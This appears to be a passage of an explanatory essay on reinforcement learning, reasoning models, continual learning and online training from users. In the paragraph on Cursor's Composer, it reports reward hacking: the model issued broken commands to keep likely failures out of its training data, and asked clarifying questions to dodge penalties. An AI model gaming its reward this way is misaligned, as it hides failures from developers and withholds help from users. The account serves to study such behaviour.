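One reading of these results is that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a base model by making its already probable answers more probable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

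They first sharpened the base model without training it, using a sampling method that favours probable answers. If the base model was twice as likely to give one complete answer as another, the method was meant to make it 16 times as likely. This helped slightly on easier problems but gave no consistent improvement on AIME problems, at least with the settings and answer lengths they used. Simple sharpening therefore does not seem to account for the gain.

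In the main test, the base model and the trained model each predicted the next token from the same unfinished answer at every step. If their most probable tokens matched, the program sampled a token from the base model. Otherwise, it used the trained model's choice. The most probable tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's choices there raised pass@1 to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training.

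Training can have a large effect even when only 4% of tokens are borrowed, because an early borrowed token can change everything the base model writes after it. With the borrowed tokens, answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504. At that length, 4% is about 250 borrowed tokens per answer.

The score also depends on which tokens the program borrows. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same, with no other help, raised pass@1 to 13.2%. When the program kept that opening but used the base model's most probable token at each disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas lowered the score to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned, among other things, when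 to stop and check.

The table shows scores from a larger run on the same problems, as percentages.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The base model had caught up with the trained model by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination did better than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. Zhang and colleagues say this does not prove that training created reasoning the base model lacked. But it does suggest that pass@256 can understate what a model learned, since the same choices solved more problems when the base model wrote the rest of the text and kept it varied.

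Other studies of small models support the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training with verifiers changes a model's final choice of words but not how the network represents arithmetic errors.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. Their problems used an invented number system. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. A model with 1.5 billion weights first imitated worked solutions, then practised longer problems by reinforcement learning. When every worked solution went forwards from the start, the model got better at the first kind of problem but not the second, and its overall accuracy levelled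 off at about 60%. When the solutions used forward and backward methods at random, accuracy rose to at least 95%. The model never developed a method of its own, and this higher accuracy came mainly from learning which method suited which problem.

### Practising the parts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain a new ability by getting better at steps it can already perform. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about once in 400 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about once in six attempts, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

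They tested this with four invented systems of calculation. In one, "forward 3" combined with "back 33" gives "back 30", with the numbers in base 7 and written as letters. They used reinforcement learning to train models with between 3 billion and 12 billion weights on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Training never included chains.

Before training, the models failed some of the chains in all 128 attempts. Afterwards, they solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. A trained model's success rate on a chain depended closely on the product of its success rates on the separate steps. The Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had already mastered, although their average improved.

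A critic can reply that a success rate of 0.0024 is not zero. At that rate, a model given 1,000 attempts would solve the problem at least once about 91% of the time, so a larger k would make the ability appear to have been there all along. But a pianist who gets through a sonata without a mistake once in 400 attempts cannot yet play it, even if she only needs to practise each passage separately.

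Training a model on separate skills does not always teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed when a problem required two of them together.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for such conflicting results. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 47210 into 72104 and then 02104. Qu trained three small models until they performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

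Reinforcement learning on combined problems then left two of the models at zero and raised the third to about 48%. Before this training, the third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start from. After Qu showed one of the failing models 100 worked examples of combined problems, its pass@1 rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

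Qu also describes a 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and others, in which models that knew two functions separately did learn, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other. Wang and colleagues' models could probably already combine operations and mainly lacked accuracy, whereas Qu's models could perform the operations but not combine them.

### When every attempt fails

Researchers on both sides accept the reason why two of Qu's models learned nothing. As with Anand and colleagues' code rewards, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts at one problem if they all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure:

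1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

A model learns least from problems just beyond its reach, because few groups of attempts at them give it something to learn from. With eight attempts per group, the chance that a group is useful is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time and about 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one group in a thousand is useful.

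One way around this is to give partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a base model earned increasing rewards for each correct step of a reasoning problem, and over 90% of its final answers became exactly right. The model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference ones. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning can only select from complete answers the base model already gives, but someone has to supply a way to check the steps.

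Cai and colleagues used a curriculum, a sequence of problems matched to the model's progress. At the start of each round, the model attempted every training problem up to 256 times, which sorted the problems by difficulty. A stronger model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the first model could solve, and the first model imitated them. Next, the first model underwent reinforcement learning on a range of hard problems where it still had some successes. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models had risen by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

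Before the curriculum, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After it, the models solved 226 of these. Some of that improvement is probably luck. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 28% of the time, and it would probably succeed in another 256 attempts without any training. The total number of unsolved cases, which fell from 538 to 350, is a fairer measure because it also includes problems that the models could solve before the curriculum but not afterwards.

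The stronger model's solutions are outside information, so the gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues compare their full procedure with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with only imitating those solutions. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones in 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues measured 68% for the base version of that model over four years of the competition. Stricter limits on answer length or format might explain the difference. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish an answer in the accepted form.

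Ordinary reinforcement learning also had very different effects on different models in this study. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did. On an easier set of problems, it lowered a Llama model's score from 74% to 55%.

Developers can also train for longer, as the chip company NVIDIA did in a project called ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the additional training expanded what the models could solve, but after thousands of steps performance stalled or began to decline. Yue and colleagues' longest run, in which pass@256 fell, lasted only 450 steps, so it could not show the effects of training for thousands.

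The follow-up project, BroRL, increases the number of attempts at each problem. For a problem with a 1% chance of success, going from 8 attempts to 512 raises the chance of a useful group from about 8% to over 99%. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 attempts to 32, which helped slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

### What pass@k can show

Pass@k can provide good evidence that reinforcement learning did not create a model's ability to solve a problem. The ability was already there if the base model solves the problem with valid reasoning in a few hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues showed this for many problems that their trained models seemed to have learned to solve.

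Pass@k, which measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. After 256 failures, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Raising k doesn't settle the question either, because a program that typed random characters would eventually write every proof. Setting a limit on k means deciding how rare success can be and still count as an ability, and Yue and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree partly about where to set that limit.

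A high pass@k also helps users only if they can identify the correct attempt. A student asking a single question, or a company without a verifier, cannot pick out the one right answer among 256. For them, a rise in pass@1 from 10% to 19% is a real improvement, even if the base model could have produced a correct answer given more attempts.

### Whether the results apply to the largest models

The largest model in these studies has 32 billion weights, and most have fewer than 10 billion. The basic mechanism should apply at any size, since a model that never succeeds produces no successes to reinforce. But a stronger base model will occasionally solve harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. The point at which a base model catches up with its trained version is unlikely to be the same in larger models, because it already varied widely between small models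 and between sets of problems.

Most of these experiments also limited the model's interaction to receiving a score for each answer. A model that runs programs or searches for documents while it works gets observations that its base model could not have produced by itself, however many answers it wrote.

Large systems have also proved theorems that no person had proved, so those proofs were not in their training text. These successes don't show how much is due to reinforcement learning rather than to the base model or a very large number of attempts. A pass@k comparison could in principle show this, but it becomes impractical for long tasks. If a base model gets each step of a 1,000-step task right 99% of the time, it completes the task about four times in 100,000 attempts. Training that raised the per-step figure to 99.9% would raise the success rate to more than one in three. A critic could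 still say that the base model could already do every step, but the base model would need tens of thousands of attempts, and a way to recognise the correct one, to complete a task that the trained model completes in about three.

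## What systems in use show

Outsiders cannot run such a comparison on the largest language models because the companies do not release the base models. DeepMind published a similar comparison for Go in 2017. It trained one network on human games and another of the same design on games the program played against itself.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program. It started with random weights and the rules of Go. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

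The program does not simply play the network's favourite move. It first runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play some way ahead and asks the network to estimate the result from there. At each position along the line, it tries the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average estimate from earlier simulations that tried move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N(a) is how often simulations have tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. After 70 simulations, 50 have tried A, with an average estimate of 0.1, and 20 have tried B, with an average of 0.3. With c = 1, A scores about 0.20 and B about 0.42, so the next simulation tries B.

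The search therefore often ends up preferring a different move from the network. Training uses this difference. Once the game is over, the program lowers the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, π(a) is the share of simulations that tried move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for it. (The full formula adds a small penalty on large weights.) The second term is the photograph sorter's loss, with the search's preferences in place of a person's label. If three quarters of the simulations went to B, training pushes the network's 0.3 towards 0.75. The next search then starts from a better network and can find better moves still.

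After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version of the network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had first been trained on human games.

The 100 wins are weak evidence of the value of self-play, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network and the search. The comparison with a network trained on human games is more informative. That network predicted human players' moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. This comparison also changes more than one thing, since self-play supplied far more games and its labels came from a search instead of from people. Training a third network on a stored copy of the self-play games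 would have helped to show how much depended on the program playing the games itself.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from computation during play. With search, it rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Its network alone rated 3,055, below the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

### AlphaZero and a weakness of self-play

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in 2018. For chess it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of processors. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its programmers built in the rules, because the search needs them to work out which position follows each move, though Harris writes that AlphaZero learned without being taught them. A successor called MuZero learned its own model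 for looking ahead and played about as well. Its training games, like AlphaZero's, took place in a simulator with fixed rules.

Self-play also leaves gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned in much the same way. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to protect in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games.

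KataGo had played millions of games against versions of itself, but those games rarely reached the ring-shaped positions used to beat it. Its weights were frozen during these matches, so it could not learn from one loss to avoid the next, whereas a human beginner would probably have started watching for rings by the third game.

### AlphaProof changes its weights during an exam

AlphaProof treats a proof as a single-player game. The state is what remains to be proved, and a move is one step of reasoning. The environment is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean either rejects the step or returns what is still unproved, so AlphaProof gets feedback during a proof as well as at the end.

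Unlike a Go program, which can always play another game, a theorem prover needs a supply of statements to attempt. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model supplied them for AlphaProof by translating about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslated statement could still be useful, because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each one, and Lean checks a proof just as strictly when the statement doesn't match the original problem.

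On the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning while it worked. It generated a great many variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on its attempts at them before returning to the original. This is a rare case of a system whose weights change in use. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one in the competition. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof spent days on problems that contestants had hours to solve.

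If a program solves a problem after two days of such training, the training may not have been necessary, since two more days of searching with the old weights might have worked too. Testing this requires giving the program the same total computing time with and without the training.

### The proofs of 2026

AlphaProof's Olympiad problems all had known solutions, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People had thought of looking there before, but most experts believed the conjecture was true, and making the idea work took considerable skill. Human mathematicians improved substantially on the result within weeks.

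In October, OpenAI released 372 more results at once. Among them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximation. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published some of her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026). She complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help, and that it cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. But she also said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz said that this one was neither of the field's standard codes, the long code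 and the short code. She still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code.

However it was trained, a model can produce a construction that surprises an expert in the literature. Lean has checked the proof, so the new construction is not just a mistake. This is strong evidence against one version of the charge, that a model can only return what its training examples contained.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* is weak evidence about interaction because it describes how the company used the model but not how the model was trained. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, along with statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports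 that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had trained o1, an earlier reasoning model, with large-scale reinforcement learning, so this model was probably trained in a similar way. It also presumably learned from a large share of all published mathematics, and it had hours of computing time for each problem. Any of these could have been decisive. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another old conjecture, that computing the permanent, a basic quantity in algebra, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different lower bounds. Since two companies can now do this, it does not depend on one company's secret, but nobody outside them can say which of the ingredients they share matters most.

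Secrecy about training data is a further difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems for almost a year and had put all the drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first could not rule out that anonymised data from such use had helped improve its models, and adds that there is no evidence that it did. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and later said that Buckmaster's prompts in the two months before the proof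 could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

Whoever is right, the dispute shows what someone would have to know before crediting a model with finding an idea by itself. It also shows that a company can train a model on text long after users typed it. A model may then learn from its use, though slowly and over several versions.

### Why most released models keep the same weights

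Between releases, a typical language model does not learn from its interactions. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* that developers train a model and then deploy it as a "static artifact", and that whatever it experiences afterwards is discarded.

Developers have practical reasons not to keep updating a model's weights while it is in use. They test a particular set of weights before release, and the results would no longer quite apply if the weights changed every hour. Millions of people also share the same weights, so a change caused by one customer's conversations would affect everybody else and might reveal something private. People could deliberately teach the model to misbehave. Training on the latest conversations can also damage older abilities, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues.

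Conversations rarely include a clear reward either. If a user asks for a recipe and then leaves, the recipe may have been perfect or useless. Dong and colleagues add that a company usually cannot rerun a user's situation to see how a different answer would have turned out. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, points out that real environments are also slow and hard to copy, and that some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, an agent might permanently delete the wrong files while it is learning.

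### What can change without new weights

A model with fixed weights θ can still behave differently from one day to the next. A language model gives each response y a probability π_θ(y | x, e), where x is the user's request and e is everything else in the context, such as earlier messages or instructions. Changing e can change the response completely.

Suppose an employee tells an assistant that "blue form" means a travel claim at her company. The assistant uses the phrase correctly for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation it no longer does, unless the application saved a note and adds it to the context. Most "memory" features work roughly this way. Tools work similarly, since a web search adds today's news to the context as text. Neither the note nor the search results change the model itself, which stays as it was at release.

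This is still a form of adaptation, and the agents of Lampinen and colleagues discovered new causes that way. Dong and colleagues have some evidence of how far it goes. They had small language models play two text games without being told the rules. In one, the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, and in the other it pushes a box to a target. After each game, the model added what it had learned to its notes for the next. The share of games it won rose as the notes accumulated but then levelled off, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the notes filling up the limited context.

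### Sutton's objection and the replies to it

Sutton considers it a fundamental defect that language models do not learn while in use. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate what people say, have no goal in the outside world, and do not change when something unexpected happens. Animals have no special training phase after which they stop learning, and Sutton thinks a system that learned continually would not need one either.

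Patel replied in a later essay that imitation and learning from experience are compatible. A model that has learned from human text is a good starting point for reinforcement learning because it already succeeds often enough to earn rewards. But Patel agreed that the lack of continual learning is a serious limitation. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the comparison with animals. He argued that a newborn zebra can run within an hour, which it cannot have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. Karpathy regards training on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution.

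Both replies defend starting from a fixed dataset, but neither addresses Sutton's point about what happens after release, since a zebra keeps learning after its first run. The best answer is adaptation in context, which Sutton himself counts as a way of adapting in his chapter with Silver. Whether that is enough depends on how much a system needs to learn. A current model's context could easily hold a new employee's first week of instructions, but not a surgeon's ten years of practice, and it is doubtful that anyone could write all of that practice down as notes.

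### Networks that stop being able to learn

Continued training alone does not fix this. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long sequence of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as pictures of two different animals, and the network kept its weights from one task to the next. With one setting, it classified about 89% of new pictures correctly on an early task but 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a simple linear classifier achieves. The later tasks were no harder on average, so the network had become worse at learning.

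A network that has lost plasticity has trouble learning new skills, which differs from forgetting old skills as it learns new ones. Part of the cause can be seen in a single unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If training changes the unit's weights so that its input is negative for every picture, its output is always 0. A small change in its weights then has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is 0 and the unit never recovers. Dohare and colleagues found that these dead units accumulated, that weights grew larger, and that the remaining units became less varied.

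Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is. From time to time it replaces one of the least useful units with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not disturb what the network already does. With this change, the network kept learning through thousands of tasks. The tasks came from a fixed source, and both versions of the network saw the same kind of sequence, so the comparison does support the explanation.

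In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) ask whether a large enough network could avoid the need to keep learning. According to the big world hypothesis, it could not, because the world always contains more than any learner can represent. They describe the learner as a small program running inside the environment it interacts with, which guarantees that the environment is bigger. They then define a goal called interactivity, which is the degree to which the learner's future behaviour is both complex and predictable from its past. In experiments, they estimate interactivity by measuring how much lower the learner's prediction errors are than those of a copy that stops learning.

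In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This conclusion depends heavily on the goal, which rewards continued adaptation by definition. An agent whose goal was to play perfect noughts and crosses could stop learning once it had mastered the game. In the experiments, ordinary networks struggled to keep adapting, as Dohare and colleagues also found. Deep linear networks, which have no units that can become permanently inactive, kept adapting, and larger ones did better.

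### Moving experience into the weights

Dong and colleagues did not stop at notes. In the second stage of their method, the model that has the notes in its context becomes a teacher, and a student with the same starting weights learns to respond like it without seeing them. The loss at each token is

KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x))

where x is the game and the response so far, and e is the notes. Suppose a player stands next to a hole. With the note "H marks a hole" in its context, the teacher avoids it with probability 0.9, while the student goes either way with probability 0.5. The loss is then about 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Afterwards the student avoids holes without the note, which frees the context for new ones.

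The updated model then plays more games, writes better notes and trains again. Performance improved over successive rounds, and by the third round the smallest model's responses on the frozen lake were about 30% shorter. After training, the student did better than the teacher had with the notes. The games provided no reward, only a description in words of what had happened. The notes worked much better than the raw records of games, and results also depended on the model learning from notes it had written itself.

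The method thus updates the model's weights using experience from a source that responds to the model. But the tests involved two small games with fixed rules, models of at most 8 billion weights and a few rounds of training. They do not show that the cycle would stay stable for a year with real users, whose requests change and whose comments are sometimes wrong.

Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance records from the engineering company Bosch, which introduced 25 new product configurations over five years. Bosch still made the older products, so a model had to learn the new configurations without forgetting the old ones, and the machines produced too much sensor data to keep it all for retraining. Methods designed for continual learning lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to alternatives such as simple fine-tuning or a separate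 model for each configuration. Comparing the methods on Bosch's records gives a good idea of which one works best as conditions change. It doesn't show how much money a factory would save by using that method, because maintenance based on a model's predictions would change which machines later fail.

### Products that retrain on their users' reactions

Some companies run the whole cycle with the public. Recommendation systems were early examples. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, described Monolith, a system that can copy newly trained weights into the live service about once a minute. The clearest published example with language models comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor.

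Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will type next, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward that the company began using in 2025. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

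0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The policy gradient requires data from the current policy, so Cursor puts each new version in front of users, collects their reactions and trains again. One round takes between an hour and a half and two hours, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers seem to have got about as much help as before, with fewer interruptions. That is valuable when interruptions break their concentration, but the model seems to have learned when to withhold a suggestion more than how to write better code.

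Cursor's account describes no control group, so some of the difference between the old model and the new one could come from changes in the users, their projects or the editor. Even a perfect comparison of the two models would not show whether the rapid updates were necessary. To test that, Cursor would need a third model trained once on a stored log of old reactions.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. They already train the model in simulated programming environments, but find the user much harder to simulate than the computer. In each round, they collect billions of tokens from real use, turn people's reactions into rewards and update the weights. The new version must pass a set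 of tests before it replaces the old one.

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. If Cursor assigned the versions at random, changes in the users or their projects would affect both groups and so cannot explain the difference. The published account does not give margins of error or the number of users. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may have improved users' mood independently of the code.

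The model also found ways to exploit the reward. Composer acts on a user's files by issuing commands in a particular format. Cursor at first excluded attempts with invalid commands from the training data, and Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data. Later it began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Cursor solved the first problem by including the broken commands as negative examples, and the second by changing the reward. A stored dataset would not have changed in response to the model's behaviour, so these episodes are good evidence that Composer's data depend on what it does. They also suggest that interaction does not automatically bring a model closer to reality.

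A user's reaction is a rough measure of what they want. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a reproducible imitation of Tab's training, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press the Tab key within ten seconds. If a programmer spends eleven seconds checking a correct suggestion, the model is therefore trained not to make it.

Composer also depends on fixed data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Composer 2 and 2.5 start from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained. Live feedback adjusts abilities the model mostly already had. Each version of Composer also stays fixed while it is in use, even if that is only five hours.

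### Predictions that change what they predict

A system does not have to use reinforcement learning to affect its own data. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is bad. With no forecast the delay is 30 minutes, and each minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to shorten the real delay by half a minute:

delay = 30 − 0.5θ

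where θ is the forecast. The first model learns from old records and predicts 30 minutes. Drivers stay away, and the delay is only 15. Retrained on the new records, the model predicts 15, more drivers come, and the delay is 22.5. The next forecasts are 22.5, 18.75 and about 20.6, and they settle at 20, where the forecast is correct.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this *performative prediction* in a paper of that title. In their notation, deploying a model with weights θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and the model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor for D(θ). They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is suitably curved and people do not react too strongly. In the traffic example, the second condition means that adding a minute to the forecast changes the delay by less than a minute. If each added minute shortened the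 delay by 1.2 minutes, a forecast of 30 minutes would eliminate the delay, so the next forecast would be 0. The delay would then return to 30 minutes, and the forecasts would keep alternating between 30 and 0.

The app uses ordinary supervised learning on a stored dataset each time. Taken over several rounds, though, its source is not fixed. What it lacks is any representation of its own influence, which shows in the gradient of its expected loss:

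∇E[loss(z; θ)] = E[∇loss(z; θ)] + E[loss(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

Here z is an example from D(θ) and p_θ(z) is its probability. The first term is the usual supervised gradient. The second, which has the form of REINFORCE, accounts for how a change in the weights changes the data. Ordinary retraining leaves out the second term, so it fits the model to each new set of records as if the model had not influenced them.

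Ignoring a prediction's effect on the outcome can be harmless when predicting traffic but serious in other cases, such as lending. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. If the borrower then defaults, the bank records the prediction as correct.

Observation alone may not reveal any of this. Once the traffic forecasts have settled at 20 minutes, the app predicts 20 every day and the delay is 20 every day. The records would look the same if the delay were 20 minutes whatever the app predicted. If the company withheld the forecast on a few randomly chosen days, the delay on those days would be 30 minutes. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports a similar experiment with search engines. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results,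 which showed how much the order influenced their clicks. A search company that trained only on its ordinary click records could easily mistake the effect of its ranking for what people had wanted to find.

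## Philosophical objections: simulated worlds, bodies and changing systems

A search company can learn how its ranking affects people because it has real users. But most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, and some critics think a simulator is just as fixed as a set of photographs. Others object that a program has no body and nothing to lose, or that the real world changes in ways no training can prepare it for.

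### Is a simulator just a larger dataset?

The objection to simulators comes from inside the field. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, call a simulator static if the set of features that can vary in it stays the same throughout training. An Atari game is static in this sense. So is NetHack, a game that builds a new dungeon for every attempt, because it always builds from the same ingredients. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

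1. A static simulator can produce only the experiences that its design allows.
2. Exploring it changes which of these experiences a learner has, and how often, but adds no others.
3. The real world contains situations that the design left out, and new ones keep arising.
4. A learner trained in a static simulator therefore has gaps in its experience, as a learner trained on a fixed dataset does.

Exploration cannot add anything that the simulator's design left out. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the simulator's probabilities, T, for what happens next. If T gives an event a probability of zero, every trajectory containing that event also has a probability of zero, whatever the policy. For example, a cleaning robot might train in simulated flats that vary in size, furniture and lighting but never have stairs. It will never fall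 down stairs in training, however much it explores. A robot that moves at random already has some chance of producing every trajectory the simulator allows, so a better exploration method only makes the informative ones more common.

Comparing a simulator to a dataset is fair in the robot's case, but a dataset lists its examples, whereas a simulator only defines which trajectories are possible, and somebody has to run it to find the good ones. Go is static by this definition, yet AlphaGo Zero discovered a great deal about it without any human games. The objection therefore shows a limit on the subjects a simulator can teach, but little about how much a learner can discover within them.

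Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming, so Jiang and colleagues' 2022 description of it as largely limited to toy simulations and very specialised uses is out of date. But a fixed set of mathematics problems with an answer key is also a static simulator by their definition.

### Generating new worlds

One reply is to let the simulator change as the learner improves. In unsupervised environment design, a teacher program chooses the settings, such as the layout of a maze, and a student program tries to complete the task. The teacher's reward can be the student's regret, which is the best possible reward minus the reward the student got. Suppose a perfect player would score 10 points in a maze. A student that scores 4 has a regret of 6, and a student that scores 10 has a regret of 0. A maze with no exit also gives a regret of 0, because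 nobody could score anything there. The teacher therefore does best by choosing mazes that can be solved but that the student has not mastered. In practice, nobody knows the best possible reward for a new maze, so programs have to estimate it.

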